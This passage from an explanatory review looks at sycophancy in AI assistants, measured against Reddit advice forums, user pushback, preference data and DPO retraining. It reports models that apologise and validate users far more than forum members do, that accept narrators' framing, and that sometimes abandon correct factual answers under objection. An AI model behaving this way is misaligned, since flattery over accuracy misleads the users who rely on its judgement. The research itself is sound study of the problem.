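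Alnasser and colleagues found that the models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, 33.1% of replies to moderate ones and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, with no matching rise in how often they revised their claims. Overall, 85% of replies validated the user, but 65% kept the original claim, and only about 2% openly pushed back. One model, told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed incorrect, agreed with the user, apologised for the error, and gave 1989 again.

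Models were somewhat less likely to keep their claim when they apologised (58.7% of replies) than when they did not (68.1%), but individual models differed widely. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 each kept their claim in more than 85% of replies with an apology, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave way. On factual questions, the first answer was right about 96% of the time, so giving way usually meant abandoning a correct answer.

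In Brown and Levinson's terms, the apology redresses the threat to the user's face without addressing the facts. People also do this, particularly in customer service. But the study didn't compare assistants with people, so it can't show whether forum members under the same pressure would apologise less. The objections and categories were also in English and drew on research into mostly Western conversation.

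### Models that have read the forum

Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, including r/AmITheAsshole, so they could be repeating verdicts from their training data. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues retold every post and then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether the result came from the forum. It answered yes at least once for 92.8% of the posts, and the researchers kept only the other 7.2%. Since the posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, the model was presumably responding to the genre rather than to particular posts.

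Contamination of this kind makes a model's agreement with the forum less impressive, because the model might have learned that a certain type of story usually earns a YTA. It also makes disagreement more informative. If a model was trained on thousands of blunt verdicts, recognises the setting, and still answers gently, unfamiliarity with the forum's norms doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of forum is a more serious problem than contamination. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their forum's judgements reflect the views of Reddit and, more broadly, Western and American norms. Voting also favours comments that sound certain. Van Nuenen deliberately treats r/relationship_advice as an extreme case, because its clear norms make differences easy to measure, and warns that friends or relatives would probably be less blunt. The gap between models and top-voted comments is therefore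 larger than the gap between models and ordinary English-speaking advisers, though none of these studies measured the second gap.

English speakers don't always accept the forum's verdicts either. Isley and colleagues used posts where both the top comment and a model had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but their participants disagreed 27% of the time. When a model clears someone the forum blamed, its verdict may be flattery of the user, or it may simply reflect a difference in judgement like the participants'.

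How often a model agrees with the forum also depends partly on the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether models gave the verdict before or after the explanation, and where the instructions appeared. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three formats they compared.

English-language forums are a particularly problematic standard for judging indirectness, which can be polite elsewhere. In a community where people correct strangers only by hinting, members might hedge as much as the models do, and ELEPHANT's method would then score those models near zero. None of these studies used an advice forum in another language as its main standard, so they show that assistants differ from American-influenced Reddit but not whom they resemble.

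### What assistants keep from the forums

Assistants keep the forum's labels, its terms for bad behaviour, its most common values and its verdicts on cases where members agree. They also seem to keep its sympathy for the narrator. People accepted the framing of 60% of requests for general advice, and forum members judge most posters not to be at fault. The models seem to exaggerate both tendencies more than they oppose them.

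The assistants mostly drop the manner of the top-voted comments, which are brief, blame people flatly and readily tell strangers what to do. Post-training is the most likely reason, though no study here compared a base model with the finished assistant on the same posts. Alternatively, a model without clues about the setting may blend Reddit with gentler sources, such as self-help articles. That could explain a good part of the results on r/relationship_advice, where the models saw no sign of the forum. It is a weaker explanation for posts that open with their forum's acronym, because a model that merely continued the text should answer those as a member would.

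Preference data pushes in the same direction, but weakly. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three public datasets. The preferred replies validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. The preferred replies were indirect 58% of the time and the rejected ones 54%, and there was no significant difference in framing. Even the rejected replies were indirect far more often than people's replies to general requests for advice (21%), though the questions were different. Most of the indirectness therefore seems to have been present before anyone ranked these replies, which suggests that it came from the example conversations or from earlier models that had already been through ranking.

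Training can also restore much of the forum's tone. The researchers used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B to validate users only where people had done so. On posts judged YTA, the model's validation rate fell from 58 points above the human rate to 3 points below it. After similar training on framing, the model still accepted users' accounts of events about as often as before. Apparently, developers can change tone with a few thousand examples, while the tendency to accept the narrator's account is harder to remove.
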